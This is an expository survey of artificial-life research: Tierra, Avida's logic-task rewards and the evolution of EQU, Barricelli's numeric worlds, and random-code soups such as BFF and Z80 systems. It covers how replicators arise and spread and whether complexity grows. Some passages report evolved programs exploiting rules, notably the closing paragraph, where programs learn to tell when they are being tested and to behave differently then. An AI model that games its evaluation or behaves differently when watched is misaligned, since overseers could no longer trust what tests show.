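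The whole sequence took about a billion instructions, which is about 17 hours of computing at the speeds Ray (1991) gives for his larger machines in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*.

### Where fitness is still present

Ray argues that in any computer model of evolution, whatever does the copying determines what counts as fit. In Tierra, each organism does its own copying in its own surroundings. No fixed fitness score could be right for the 45-instruction parasite, because it does better than its host when hosts are common and worse when they are rare. Ray also did not program any reward for parasitism or resistance.

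Ray did, however, write rules that affect which organisms reproduce. The slicer and the reaper are part of the physics of the organisms' universe, and he told the Messenger, a University of Delaware publication, that only this universe's physics and chemistry were predefined. Ray describes an "implicit fitness function" in Tierra that favours programs which need less processor time to copy themselves. The reaper comes closer to an explicit one, because it ranks organisms partly by their errors and uses the ranking to decide which die. It does not choose parents or measure progress towards a goal, so Tierra still differs greatly from a genetic algorithm.

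Organisms can also evolve to exploit a rule in ways its designer did not intend. In one run, Ray set the number of instructions each organism could execute per turn equal to its length. After 15 billion instructions, he found an organism whose genome was 36 instructions long but which requested 72 instructions' worth of memory for each copy. Tierra measured length by memory requested, so it gave the organism double the processor time. The same organism copied three instructions on each pass through its loop, a technique programmers call loop unrolling. As a result, it executed six instructions for each one it copied, down from ten.

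### How the novelty declined

When programs got equal turns, they shrank to a minimum length and got no shorter, even in much longer runs. This minimum was 22 instructions in some runs and 27 or 30 in others, although the runs differed only in their random numbers. Ray concluded that the programs were stuck at different local optima. At the most productive mutation rate, they could reach the minimum within 300 million executed instructions.

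When each program got processor time in proportion to its length, change came in bursts. Programs of 80-odd instructions dominated for between 178 million and 1.44 billion executed instructions. Then, within another one or two million, programs of about 400 to 800 instructions took over. New lengths also kept appearing, 366 in a run of 526 million executed instructions and 1,180 in a run of 2.56 billion. But a program of a new length may behave just like an old one, differing only in some added useless code.

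Russell Standish tested this in *Open-Ended Artificial Evolution* by measuring complexity separately from length. His measure, in units of one instruction, is

*C* = *ℓ* − log₃₂ *ω*

where *ℓ* is the length of a program and *ω* is the number of programs of that length that behave in the same way. Suppose an 80-instruction program has 20 positions that could hold any of the 32 instructions without changing its behaviour, while the other 60 each allow only one. Then *ω* is 32²⁰ and the complexity is 60. Adding 100 more useless instructions would raise *ℓ* and log₃₂ *ω* equally, leaving *C* at 60.

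Standish pitted organisms from a run of six billion instructions against one another in pairs to decide which programs behave alike. He then grouped those that had the same effects on all the others, which left 26 distinct types. Programs received execution time in proportion to their length, and they grew from 80 instructions to 526, but their complexity did not increase. By his estimates, the ancestor had a complexity of about 70, and none of the other 25 types exceeded it. The nine types that appeared after the first two billion instructions all scored below 44.

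Standish's dates also show that new behaviour became rarer. Seventeen of the 26 types appeared within the first 402 million instructions and only nine in the remaining 5.6 billion. This is one run, and Standish warns that useful complexity might take much longer to accumulate in the junk code. His results also depend on how he defined behaviour, which was by effects on other organisms. Even so, they are consistent with Ray's own assessment in *Network Tierra* (1997) that the original experiment had produced "only modest increases in complexity".

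### Why Tierra stalls

The pressure towards short programs is an obvious possible cause of the stall, since useful new code usually makes a program longer. But Standish's run had no such pressure, and its programs filled up with junk. In *The influence of parsimony and randomness on complexity growth in Tierra*, Standish therefore tried values of *p* from 0.9 to 1. The most complex organisms appeared at about 0.95 to 0.96, where halving a program's length makes it copy itself only about 3 per cent faster. Pressure this weak may be enough to remove junk without removing useful code. It raised peak complexity but did not prevent the stall. In the best run, one organism reached nearly twice the ancestor's complexity within the first 50 million instructions, but the last organism more complex than the ancestor appeared at 4.1 billion, and after that only simple ones arose.

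Limited memory is another possible cause. A soup that holds 375 ancestors has room for only about 50 programs of 600 instructions, and in a population that small, chance can easily eliminate a useful mutant. When Standish set *p* to 1, programs grew until one took up more than half the memory and had no room to copy itself, which ended the run. His soup was about twice the size of Ray's, so doubling the memory did not solve the problem. *Complexity of Networks (reprise)* (2009) adds that the largest organisms can never become numerous enough for Tierra to save them, so its records may understate what evolved.

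Mutation also limits length, because longer programs are more likely to be copied with errors. At one error per 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied, the 80-instruction ancestor makes an error roughly once every 12 to 31 copies, while a 1,000-instruction program makes one every 1 to 2.5 copies. Ray saw two communities die out soon after programs of 700 to 1,400 instructions came to dominate them, and he suspected that hardly any genomes could still copy themselves accurately. This helps explain why programs stop growing, but not why the additional code in the 526-instruction programs did so little.

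Standish also suspected that Tierra's random number generator was limiting complexity. Most simulations generate random numbers with a short algorithm, and an algorithm cannot create information, so the complexity of the whole system has a ceiling. He replaced Tierra's generator with one that draws on physical sources of randomness inside the computer. Complexity seemed slightly higher, but he judged the difference unlikely to be statistically significant. The ceiling is probably too high to matter in Tierra. A complexity of 70 instructions is only 350 bits, and the simulator's own code, which counts towards the ceiling, contains far more information.

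The remaining explanation is that Tierra's world is too simple. Besides the organisms themselves, it contains only processor time and uniform memory. Once programs copy efficiently and have exhausted the ways of using one another's code, there may be little left to adapt to. *How Turing parasites expand the computational landscape of digital life* (2019) gives this some support with a model in which simulated agents must predict a randomly changing environment. In that model, parasites can make both their hosts and themselves more complex, apparently without limit. Tierra also had parasites, but its environment gave programs almost nothing to predict.

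Ray tried to make Tierra's environment more varied by running it across a network of real computers. The program ran in the background on each machine, using processor time that other software left over, and stopped for ten minutes whenever someone touched the keyboard or mouse (Ray, 1998). The supply of processor time therefore varied by place and hour, so organisms that could sense conditions and move between machines might do better. The first three tests, from November 1996 to January 1997, lasted a few days each and involved about 140 machines in Japan, the United States and Europe.

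*Evolution of differentiated multi-threaded digital organisms* (Ray and Hart, 1999) started from a hand-written organism with ten "cells", each a separate thread of execution. Two cells handled reproduction and eight gathered information. *Open-Ended Artificial Evolution* reports that Ray's team evolved organisms that kept their many cells despite mutation, but that complexity did not grow.

Because Ray and Hart had written the division of labour themselves, its survival shows only that selection could maintain it. The result also does little to refute the idea that Tierra's world was too simple, because the organisms still competed for processor time, even if its supply now varied. Avida enriched the environment differently, by rewarding organisms for arithmetic tasks, and there complexity did increase.

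## What do Avida's task rewards change?

Chris Adami, Charles Ofria and Titus Brown developed Avida, based on Tierra, at the California Institute of Technology in 1993. Unlike Tierra's organisms, Avida's can get extra processor time by performing logic tasks from a list the researcher writes. The tasks don't directly help an organism copy itself, but an organism that performs them runs faster and so finishes each copy sooner.

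### Separate memories, a grid and merit

Each organism in Avida has its own memory, which by default no other organism can read or run. This rules out parasites like Tierra's. Researchers later added parasites to Avida, but they had to write the rules of infection themselves.

Avida's organisms usually live on a grid, one to a cell. *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, 2003) describes the best-known experiment, in which the grid held 3,600 organisms. Each offspring went into its parent's cell or one of the eight around it, chosen at random, and replaced whatever was there. An organism that copied itself slowly was therefore likely to die before it finished.

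Avida measures time in updates, during which organisms execute 30 instructions each on average. Each organism's share of this processor time is proportional to the length of its genome multiplied by its merit, a number that depends on the tasks it has performed. If an organism executes *n* instructions to make one copy, then

fitness = (length × merit) / *n* = merit × (length / *n*)

Lenski and colleagues define replication efficiency as a program's length divided by *n*, the number of instructions it executes to copy itself. Their ancestor had 50 instructions and executed 189 to make a copy, so its efficiency was about 0.26. Only 15 of its instructions were needed for copying, and the other 35 did nothing, which left room for new code.

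### The nine tasks

Organisms can read 32-bit numbers from their surroundings, manipulate them and output a result. An organism's merit increases if all 32 bits of its output are correct for a listed task, and each task counts only once in a lifetime. The only logic instruction in Avida's language is "nand", which returns 0 where both inputs are 1 and 1 everywhere else, so organisms have to build every other logic function from it. Lenski and colleagues set the reward for each task at 2 to the power of the number of nand operations it requires.

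| Task | Output is 1 where | Nand operations | Merit multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| NOT | the input is 0 | 1 | 2 |
| NAND | the inputs are not both 1 | 1 | 2 |
| AND | both inputs are 1 | 2 | 4 |
| OR_N | A is 1 or B is 0 | 2 | 4 |
| OR | at least one input is 1 | 3 | 8 |
| AND_N | A is 1 and B is 0 | 3 | 8 |
| NOR | both inputs are 0 | 4 | 16 |
| XOR | the inputs differ | 4 | 16 |
| EQU | the inputs are equal | 5 | 32 |

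An organism that performs NOT, AND and OR has a merit of 2 × 4 × 8 = 64. It runs 64 times as fast as an organism of the same length that performs no tasks, and if the two are equally efficient at copying, it reproduces 64 times as fast. If the additional code reduced its efficiency by a third, it would still reproduce about 43 times as fast. Adding EQU would raise its merit to 2,048, and performing all nine tasks would raise it to 2²⁵, or about 34 million. These advantages are only relative, because the average organism always executes 30 instructions per update. Once every organism performs the same tasks, none of them gains an advantage from doing so.

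### How EQU evolved

EQU is the hardest task on the list. One way to build it, shown here with four-bit inputs X = 1100 and Y = 1010, is:

| Step | Operation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | X nand Y | 0111 |
| 2 | X nand step 1 | 1011 |
| 3 | Y nand step 1 | 1101 |
| 4 | step 2 nand step 3 | 0110 |
| 5 | step 4 nand step 4 | 1001 |

An organism that outputs the result of step 1 earns the reward for NAND, and one that outputs the result of step 4 earns the reward for XOR. Selection can therefore preserve parts of EQU before any organism performs all of it. An organism also needs instructions to read the inputs, move numbers around and output the answer. The shortest program for EQU that Lenski and colleagues could write by hand had 19 instructions, and it could not copy itself.

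Fifty populations evolved for 100,000 updates each, or nearly 16,000 generations at the ancestor's speed, and EQU evolved in 23 of them. In another 50 populations, only EQU was rewarded, and it never evolved, although these populations produced more genotypes on average (21.5 million against 12.2 million).

Lenski and colleagues tested whether any particular simpler task was necessary by removing the reward for one or two of the eight at a time. They ran ten populations for each of the 36 possible combinations. EQU evolved at least once under every combination, and in 124 of the 360 populations overall (34 per cent). It evolved in 46 per cent of populations when they rewarded every task, but the difference could easily be due to chance. EQU therefore depended on having some simpler tasks to build on, but not on any specific one or pair.

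Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect in a much newer system, described in *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*. They gave programs 32 polynomials to calculate. Populations that worked on one polynomial in isolation solved only some of the simplest, and partial credit for nearly correct answers did not significantly help. When the researchers divided the same number of programs among all 32 polynomials and drew 5 per cent of partners from the whole population, the programs solved many more. Code that had evolved for easier polynomials could then spread to groups working on harder ones.

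### One lineage and its harmful mutations

Lenski and colleagues traced the ancestry of the most common final genotype in one of the successful populations, counting a step whenever an offspring's genome differed from its parent's. EQU appeared at step 111. Of those 111 steps, 45 raised fitness, 48 had no effect and 18 lowered it. Most of the harmful mutations reduced fitness by less than 3 per cent, but two reduced it by more than half. One of these two disrupted copying, and the next mutation in the lineage repaired the damage.

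The other was at step 110, where a mutation destroyed the organism's ability to perform NAND. This halved its merit from *M* to *M*/2, a severe disadvantage, and only two individuals ever had this genotype. The next mutation produced EQU and destroyed AND, which multiplied merit by 32/4, to 4*M*. Together, the two mutations were very beneficial.

Lenski and colleagues tested whether EQU depended on the harmful mutation or whether that mutation had just happened to precede a good one. When they reversed the harmful mutation in the first organism that performed EQU, the organism lost EQU. In five of the 23 populations that evolved EQU, a harmful mutation came immediately before the one that produced it, and in three of those five, EQU depended on the harmful mutation.

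The first organism in the traced lineage to perform EQU had 60 instructions, and disabling any one of 35 of them destroyed EQU. Twenty-two of these were also necessary for simpler tasks. Only one of the 35 was new in that generation, so EQU appeared suddenly even though its code had accumulated over many generations.

The reversal experiment showed that EQU needed the earlier mutation in that particular genome, but not how much the mutation had raised the chance of EQU evolving. A replay experiment can measure this by restarting evolution many times from different points in a population's history. For example, one could start a hundred runs from the genotype before step 110 and a hundred from the genotype after it, then compare how often EQU evolves. Ferguson and Lalejini (2026), in *Identifying potentiating events in evolutionary search using replay experiments*, explain how to design such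 experiments and mention Avida studies that have used them, including one on harmful mutations. Their own example uses genetic programming, in which a fitness function selects among programs. They found that a population's chance of eventually solving a problem could rise without any rise in its fitness, so a record of fitness alone can miss the events that made a later innovation likely.

### Are the rewards a fitness function?

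One can read Avida's list of tasks as a fitness function that limits which new functions selection can reward. The researcher decides which outputs count and how much merit each earns, and an organism that calculates anything else gains none. The nine tasks allow only 2⁹ = 512 combinations. The lineage that Lenski and colleagues traced performed all nine from step 306 onwards, after which its merit could not rise any further. *Cascade of Complexity in Evolving Predator-Prey Dynamics* (2007) describes the same limitation more generally, with complexity increasing for some time and then levelling off when Avida's organisms evolve in a single niche.

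The list can also be read as an environment in which tasks are ways of obtaining energy. *Evolution takes multiple paths to evolvability when facing environmental change* (Kumawat, Lalejini and colleagues, 2024) takes this view. It argues that researchers do not assign fitness in Avida and can only measure it, as the outcome of organisms interacting with their surroundings. An organism with a high merit but a broken copying routine leaves no offspring, and no one specifies how a task must be performed. Across the 23 successful populations, EQU first appeared after 51 to 721 steps. No simpler task was performed by all of the organisms whose offspring first performed EQU.

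Lenski and colleagues anticipated the complaint that they had "stacked the deck" by rewarding simpler tasks that could lead to EQU. They reply that evolutionary theory requires useful intermediate stages, so an experiment without them would not test the theory. They also rewarded every logic function of one or two inputs except ECHO, which just returns its input, rather than picking stages to suit a particular route. However, they chose to reward harder tasks more, and populations rewarded only for EQU failed to evolve it, which shows how much depended on the intermediate rewards.

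Fitness in Avida is the product of merit, a score written by the designer, and replication efficiency, which is not scored by the designer. In the traced lineage, only 13 of the 45 beneficial steps up to and including EQU added a task. Merit cannot rise without a new task, so the other 32 must have improved replication efficiency. Selection therefore acted on more than the designer's score, though the score was often the more powerful factor, since a new task at least doubles an organism's merit unless the organism also loses a task. The environment reading is right about how organisms came to perform the tasks, but the list still limits which tasks can earn a reward, as the fitness-function reading holds.

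### Rewards that run out

The rewards in the 2003 experiment are somewhat awkward to treat as resources, because they never ran out. An organism earned the same multiple for NOT whether it was the only one performing it or one of 3,600. If the rewards work like food, limiting the supply should let specialists coexist by consuming different resources.

In *Adaptive Radiation from Resource Competition in Digital Organisms*, Chow, Wilke and colleagues (2004) tested this with nine resources, one for each task. Each resource flowed in at a constant rate, and organisms used it up by performing its task. The population of 3,000 had no grid, and offspring replaced randomly chosen organisms, so separate species could not survive just by living in different places. Because the organisms reproduce asexually, Chow and colleagues defined a species as a cluster of closely related organisms.

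Up to six species evolved from a single ancestor and coexisted. In the community described in most detail, each of the six species used more of at least one resource than any other species. A species that became rare could recover, because the resources it specialised in then became more plentiful. The community remained stable when mutation was switched off.

The number of species was highest when resources flowed in at an intermediate rate. When resources were very scarce, performing tasks was not worthwhile. When they were very abundant, a single fast-copying species took over, performing only the easiest tasks. Chow and colleagues had not made harder tasks more valuable, so organisms gained little from performing them when resources for easy tasks were plentiful.

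*The Evolution of Digital Communities Under Limited Resources* (Walker, 2012) combines limited resources with larger rewards for harder tasks. In this version, an organism that performs a task takes 0.25 per cent of what remains of the resource tied to that task, up to a maximum of one unit. If it takes *A* units and the task requires *V* nand operations, its merit is multiplied by 2^(*V* × *A*).

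| Units of resource remaining | Units taken (*A*) | Reward for NOT | Reward for EQU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 or more | 1 | 2 | 32 |
| 200 | 0.5 | 1.41 | 5.66 |
| 40 | 0.1 | 1.07 | 1.41 |

EQU evolved in 167 of Walker's 200 populations with limited resources, compared with 67 of 200 with unlimited ones. Gaining EQU often means losing other tasks, and Walker found strong evidence that the difference arose partly because those losses reduce merit less when resources are limited. Suppose a mutation gives an organism EQU but destroys NOT and NOR. With unlimited resources, its merit is multiplied by 32 for EQU and divided by 2 × 16 for the lost tasks, so it does not change. With limited resources, suppose other organisms have reduced the supplies for NOT and NOR to 40 units each, while the supply for EQU is still full. Losing the two tasks then divides merit by only 2^(0.1 + 0.4), or 1.41, and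 EQU still multiplies it by 32, so merit rises about 23-fold.

Diversity seems to have been another cause, but more diversity did not always help. Diversity peaked at an inflow of about 10 units per update, while EQU evolved most often at 100. The typical organism performed only two tasks at an inflow of 10, compared with six at 100, so it had fewer parts to build EQU from. When Walker limited each organism to rewards for three tasks, the number of populations that evolved EQU fell from 167 to 131 at an inflow of 100, and from 67 to 17 with unlimited resources.

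Walker also ran populations in which EQU earned no reward. Whenever a mutation would have produced EQU, she recorded it and substituted another random mutation. The median number of such mutations per 1,000 updates was 28.6 at an inflow of 100 and 3.6 with unlimited resources. Competition over the simpler tasks had therefore led the populations to evolve genomes that were more likely to produce EQU by mutation.

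These results support the environment reading. Walker's populations converged on one type of generalist when resources were unlimited. With limited resources, an organism's gain from a task depended on what its competitors were doing, and several ways of living could coexist. But this dependence on competitors doesn't show that the designer's score has disappeared. Hintze scored agents for visiting rarely crossed squares, and those agents also affected each other's scores even though their fitness function was hard-coded.

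The limit on new functions also remains. In Chow and colleagues' experiments, the number of species increased for a time and then levelled off, although Walker calls Avida "a true instantiation of open-ended evolution". New species kept replacing old ones, and occasionally a single newcomer displaced two. Olson (2013), in *Evolving ecosystems can change more than previously thought*, let ecosystems in Avida evolve for 500,000 updates, or about 60,000 generations, and recorded which species were present. After another 500,000 updates, the species had changed drastically. The species in these communities keep changing, but they can still be dividing up the same list of resources.

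### Changing environments

Changing which tasks earn rewards can also keep a population from settling. Kumawat and colleagues alternated between two environments, A and B, that rewarded different sets of three tasks. Each environment doubled an organism's merit for every rewarded task it performed and multiplied it by 0.8 for every task rewarded in the other environment. An organism that performed only A's three tasks had a merit of 8 in A. After a switch to B, its merit fell to 0.8³, or about 0.51, while an organism that performed only B's three tasks had a merit of 8.

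The environment switched about every 3, 30 or 300 generations, depending on the experiment. After about 30,000 generations, Kumawat and colleagues took the most common genotype in each population and made every possible version with one or two mutations, more than three million per genotype. They counted how many of these mutants were perfectly adapted to the other environment. The median was about 45,800 when the environment had switched every 30 generations, about 4,600 when it had switched every 300, and one in populations that had lived only in environment A.

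Populations that experienced the 30-generation cycle had therefore evolved genomes that one or two mutations could easily convert from suiting one environment to suiting the other. After a switch, their lineages typically adapted within 3 updates, compared with 19 for the 300-generation cycle. Although the ability to adapt was not itself rewarded, it evolved because lineages that could switch quickly left more descendants over many changes. When the environment changed every 30 generations but the rewarded tasks were chosen at random, the median was only 16 mutants, so this kind of evolvability depended on the same environments returning.

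Kumawat and colleagues moved the evolved organisms to an environment with 127 new tasks and let them evolve for another 30,000 generations. If the mutation rate had been fixed during the earlier evolution, an organism's history did not significantly affect how many new tasks its descendants acquired.

History did matter when the mutation rate could evolve. Populations on the 30-generation cycle and in a constant environment started with the same mutation rate, but the rate ended about 125 times as high on the 30-generation cycle. Descendants of the 30-generation populations acquired a median of about 42 of the new tasks, compared with 30 for descendants of the original ancestor and 18 for descendants of the 3-generation populations. To check whether the mutation rate was responsible, Kumawat and colleagues transplanted the evolved rates into organisms from the fixed-rate experiments, and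 the differences reappeared.

In the 127-task environment, even the populations from the 30-generation cycle typically acquired only about a third of the tasks, so a longer list can leave plenty of room for further evolution. But Kumawat and colleagues still wrote the list and decided when the environment would change, and their organisms could neither sense a change nor cause one.

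## Can evolution begin without a fitness function or a first replicator?

Ray wrote Tierra's ancestor by hand, and researchers usually start Avida with a handwritten program too. Starting this way skips the origin of the first replicator, which natural selection cannot explain because selection needs something that already reproduces. Other researchers have started from random numbers or random code and waited for a replicator, meaning anything that causes copies of itself to be made. These experiments let researchers study a replicator's origin, its spread and the later growth of other functions separately, and the three depend on different conditions.

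### Early experiments

Nils Aall Barricelli ran the first of these experiments at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton between 1953 and 1956, according to *Digital Genesis* (2015). *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence* (Ashford, Cvjetko and colleagues, 2026) describes his world as a row of up to 512 cells, each either empty or holding a positive or negative whole number. In every generation, a number *n* copies itself *n* cells to the right, or to the left if it is negative. If another number *m* already occupies that cell, *n* also copies itself to the cell *m* places from where it started. For example, a 5 in cell 10 copies itself to cell 15 and, if cell 15 holds −3, also to cell 7. When different numbers arrive in the same cell, a collision rule determines what goes there, such as nothing or their sum.

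The 5 gets its second copy only because of the −3, so numbers can help one another reproduce. Barricelli started from random numbers and obtained groups that reproduced together as a repeating pattern, which he called symbioorganisms. He also reported parasites, and patterns that repaired themselves after damage. Ashford and colleagues, who rebuilt the system, note that he lacked the resources to verify these properties rigorously. They have so far only proposed a test of the repair.

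Barricelli's rules made every number copy itself, so he showed how larger reproducing units can form, but not how copying starts. His worlds also usually stalled when a single simple symbioorganism took over and the world began to repeat itself periodically, an outcome he called "organized homogeneity". He claimed to have solved this by using different collision rules in different regions, or by exchanging segments between parallel worlds. In later work, when two symbioorganisms tried to reproduce into the same space, he decoded their numbers into strategies for a simple game called Tac Tix, and the winner reproduced.

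Later researchers replaced numbers with computer code. In Coreworld, which Steen Rasmussen and colleagues described in 1990, programs ran in parallel in a shared memory and used up a local supply of energy. Two-instruction replicators often took over, but when the researchers added a more complex working replicator, its own copying errors eventually drove it extinct. In 1996 Andrew Pargellis reported replicators that arose in random code, either fully working from the start or through mutations of imperfect ones. John Koza also found self-replicating Lisp programs by random search, according to *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025).

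### How rare are replicators?

*Does self-replication imply evolvability?* (2015) reports that Avida's designers started with a handwritten program partly because they assumed that replicators were too rare to find at random. A standard replicator has 15 instructions, each chosen from a set of 26. If it were the only replicator of that length, a search testing a billion programs per second would take about 50,000 years to find it. In *From Entropy to Information*, Adami and LaBar (2015) tested one billion random programs of that length and found 58 replicators.

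Replicators are this common because many of their instructions can vary without stopping them from copying. If a fraction *f* of all programs replicate, the information needed to replicate, measured in instructions, is

*I* = −log₂₆ *f*

For 58 in a billion, *I* is about 5.1. Finding a replicator is therefore about as hard as guessing five particular instructions, not 15.

The mix of instructions also affects how many programs can replicate. Adami and LaBar generated another billion programs, using each instruction as often as it occurred in the 58 replicators. They found 14,495 replicators, 250 times as many. However, they had to find some replicators first to know which mix to use.

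In *Origin of Life in a Digital Microcosm* (2017), C G, LaBar and colleagues tested all of the nearly 209 billion possible eight-instruction Avida programs. They found 914 replicators, and none among the programs with seven instructions. All 914 contained Avida's instructions for allocating memory, copying an instruction and splitting off the offspring. To replicate, a random Avida program therefore has to combine operations designed for reproduction, which is easier than building them.

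### Computational Life

Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024), in *Computational Life*, gave random programs less help. They used BFF, an extension of the minimal programming language Brainfuck. BFF has instructions that copy a single byte from one place to another, but none that creates an offspring. Only ten of the 256 possible byte values are instructions, and BFF uses zero to end loops.

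The "soup" starts with 131,072 programs of 64 random bytes each. In every epoch, the system joins random pairs of programs end to end and runs each pair as a single 128-byte program for a limited number of steps. It then cuts the result in half and returns both halves to the soup without scoring them. Instructions and data occupy the same bytes, so a running program can rewrite itself or its partner. The number of programs never changes, so a new copy can appear only by overwriting something else.

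One of the replicators that evolved consists mainly of a loop that copies one byte at a time. It reads the program from left to right but writes to the partner's half from right to left, so the copy comes out backwards. The program is a palindrome, so the backwards copy is identical to the original.

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues did not inspect every program for the ability to copy. They detected takeovers by measuring how much of the soup's order comes from relations between bytes. In simplified form, their measure is

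high-order entropy = entropy of the individual bytes − compressed size per byte

In a random soup, each byte has 8 bits of entropy and a compression program cannot shrink the data, so the difference is about zero. If the soup instead consists of copies of one program whose 64 bytes are all different, each byte has 6 bits of entropy but the whole soup compresses to almost nothing, so the difference is close to 6.

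They also gave every byte a unique label, which copying instructions copied along with the byte. The soup started with about eight million labels. The number settled at around three million if no replicator took over, but dropped suddenly if one did, as a few labels spread through the soup. In one run, they used the labels to trace the first replicator to a particular program at epoch 2,355.

They carried out 1,000 runs of each of four kinds:

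| Starting soup | Length of run | Runs with a takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Random programs | 16,000 epochs | 40% |
| Random programs, no mutation, fixed sequence of pairings | 16,000 epochs | about 50% |
| Random programs | 128 epochs | 0.3% |
| Random programs and one handwritten replicator | 128 epochs | 22% |

Too few of the short runs ended in a takeover for replicators to have been common in the random starting soups. Takeovers were just as common without background mutation, so they don't require it. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that replicators arise mainly because programs modify themselves and one another.

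The choice of language still matters a lot. In a version of Forth, a single byte can copy itself, and replicators took over within 1,000 epochs in almost every run. In SUBLEQ, a language with only one instruction, the shortest replicator the researchers could write took 60 bytes. They designed a variant that allowed one of 25 bytes, but random soups in both versions produced no replicators, even after billions of executions. When they added a handwritten replicator, it often took over quickly. Replicators can therefore spread in SUBLEQ, but they seem to be too rare to arise by chance.

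### Is interaction needed to find a replicator?

A soup's compressed size reveals a replicator only if the replicator takes over the soup, and most of the handwritten replicators in the seeded runs did not. In *BFF*, Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026) therefore built a detector that tests individual programs. Luca Versari and Blaise Agüera y Arcas, two of the paper's five authors, had also worked on *Computational Life*.

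The detector joins a program to 64 random bytes and runs the pair. It then takes the second half, joins it to fresh random bytes and runs the new pair, for five generations in all. It repeats this process several times with different random bytes. A program counts as a replicator if at least 48 of its 64 bytes come out consistently.

Knierim and colleagues used the detector to compare the soup with a search that generates random programs and never lets them interact. Each interaction in the soup counts as two programs tested, because it changes two programs.

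| Source of programs | Mean number tested before the first replicator | Speed compared with the soup |
|---|---|---|
| Random, all byte values equally likely | 29 million | 0.17 |
| Interaction in the soup | 5 million | 1 |
| Random, with the byte frequencies that the soup writes shortly before a takeover | 1.7 million | 3 |
| Random, each byte equally likely to be an instruction or not | 450,000 | 11 |
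| The same, with the value 64 added to the instructions | 94,000 | 53 |

The value 64 helps because it can set the reading and writing positions exactly one program length apart. Knierim and colleagues describe this last search as roughly 25 times more efficient than the soup, but their figures give about 53 when the soup's five million programs are divided by 94,000. They may have divided its 2.5 million interactions instead, which gives 27.

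These results weaken the case that interaction is an especially good way to find replicators. But the comparison favours random search, which replaces all 64 bytes every time, whereas an interaction in the soup typically changes only 1 or 2 per cent of them. So Knierim and colleagues also tried mutating each byte with a fixed probability. At 2 per cent, the search tested a mean of 200 million programs with all byte values equally likely and 10 million with the soup's own frequencies, both slower than the soup. The two hand-designed mixes were still faster than the soup, at 2.1 million and 520,000.

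When random search changes programs at about the same rate as the soup does, it finds replicators faster than the soup only if someone has chosen a good mix of bytes. Choosing one requires knowing only which bytes are instructions, and a natural environment might happen to be rich in the right ingredients. Interaction does much better than mutation that treats all bytes alike, but it is neither necessary for finding replicators nor the fastest way to find them.

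Knierim and colleagues also tested whether replicators have to be assembled in stages, from pieces that earlier copying had already joined. They cancelled any interaction that joined pieces beyond a set level of complexity. Replicators still appeared, though somewhat more slowly under the strictest limits. Even when they banned copying altogether, so that programs could only raise or lower a byte by one, a replicator appeared within 50 million epochs in 40 per cent of runs.

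### What replicators need in order to spread

With these limits on copying, the replicators that appeared did not take over, which is unsurprising because replicators spread by copying. Similarly, a search that keeps its programs apart may find a replicator, but the replicator will have no other program to overwrite. A replicator can therefore appear without interaction between programs, but needs it to spread.

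A replicator can also disappear before it spreads. When two programs are joined, the left one runs first, and half the time a lone replicator is on the right, where its partner may destroy it.

How fast a replicator spreads depends on which programs can interact. If any two can, the number of copies can roughly double at each step, and 17 doublings are enough to fill a soup of 131,072 programs. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues also placed programs on a grid where they could interact only with others up to two cells away. Replicators then spread as a wave, and the time they took to fill the grid grew with the length of its sides. This slower spread gave different kinds of replicator more opportunity to coexist and compete.

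### When other functions grow

A replicator that spreads may never do anything except copy itself. C G and colleagues evolved ten populations from each of their 914 replicators in an environment that rewarded Avida's nine logic tasks. There were two types of replicator, which used different instructions to jump from one part of the program to another. Nearly all the replicators evolved to reproduce faster, but only one type evolved the ability to perform any of the tasks within the experiment's 20,000 updates. The way the first replicator copies itself can therefore limit what its descendants do, at least over that period.

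Cicala and colleagues combined random starting programs with tasks. Their programs are 32 bytes long and use the instructions of the Z80, a real microprocessor. The population of 524,288 is divided into 32 niches, each of which is a separate grid with its own polynomial, such as 2*n* or *n*² + *n*. Before a program can interact, the system tests it on three values of *n* between 0 and 15. A program that fails has a 0.3 chance of interacting. For a program that passes, the chance is

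1 − 0.3 × *k* / 512

where *k* is the average number of steps it ran in the test, up to a maximum of 512. A program that finishes in 50 steps has a chance of about 0.97, so it gets to run with a partner roughly three times as often as one that fails.

The polynomial test is imposed from outside, but passing it doesn't produce offspring. A program that passes but cannot copy itself runs more often until a replicator overwrites it. Avida's rewards, by contrast, speed up organisms written in a language that already includes instructions for reproduction.

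Replicators and programs that could solve polynomials both evolved from random bytes. The earliest replicators repeated a pair of instructions, one to load two bytes and one to write them into the partner's half. Because they had no loop, they needed all 32 bytes to copy themselves. As they spread, they displaced the programs that could solve polynomials, and the number of solved tasks fell.

Replicators based on LDIR, a Z80 instruction that copies a block of memory, later replaced them. Such a replicator needs only four bytes, which leaves 28 for arithmetic. The number of solved tasks recovered and then grew as these replicators took over.

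When Cicala and colleagues removed the tasks, the compact replicators still took over, but more slowly. They took over partly because they tolerate mutation better. A mutation at a random position misses the four essential bytes 28 times out of 32, so about a third of programs would keep all four intact through eight mutations. Tasks speed up the takeover because free space can then hold code that earns more interactions. Removing the tasks also raised every program's chance of interaction to 1, so a lack of interaction cannot explain the slower takeover.

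Tasks mattered more when the researchers disabled LDIR and two related instructions. Programs could then become more compact only by building a loop around an instruction that copies one byte at a time. Such loops consistently took over under pressure from the tasks, but without tasks they had not fully taken over after ten million epochs.

Reward alone did not produce solutions to hard tasks, and populations working on a single polynomial in isolation solved at most 15 of the 32. Cicala and colleagues relate this to the "objective paradox", in which aiming directly at a difficult goal can prevent a search from reaching it. Dividing the population among the polynomials did not help by itself. Programs solved only linear polynomials such as 2*n* when there was no exchange between niches, and they solved significantly fewer tasks when 50 per cent of partners came from the whole population than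 when 5 per cent did.

Cicala and colleagues had whole populations work through a sequence of polynomials, moving to the next once a program solved the current one. A sequence based on the ancestry of earlier solutions, which began with 2*n*, *n*² + *n* and 2*n*² + *n*, led to much better results on quadratic and cubic polynomials than one a person might choose, which began with *n*, *n*² and *n*³. This may be because *n*² + *n* is easier for the programs to compute than *n*². One evolved program calculates *n*² by first working out *n*² + *n* and then subtracting *n*.

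Running the test also had a side effect. A value in the processor was usually above zero during the test but always zero during interactions. Nobody had designed this value as a signal, but in a minority of runs, programs evolved to use the difference. Some stopped early only when being tested, and others skipped their copying code during the test, which saved steps without reducing their ability to reproduce.

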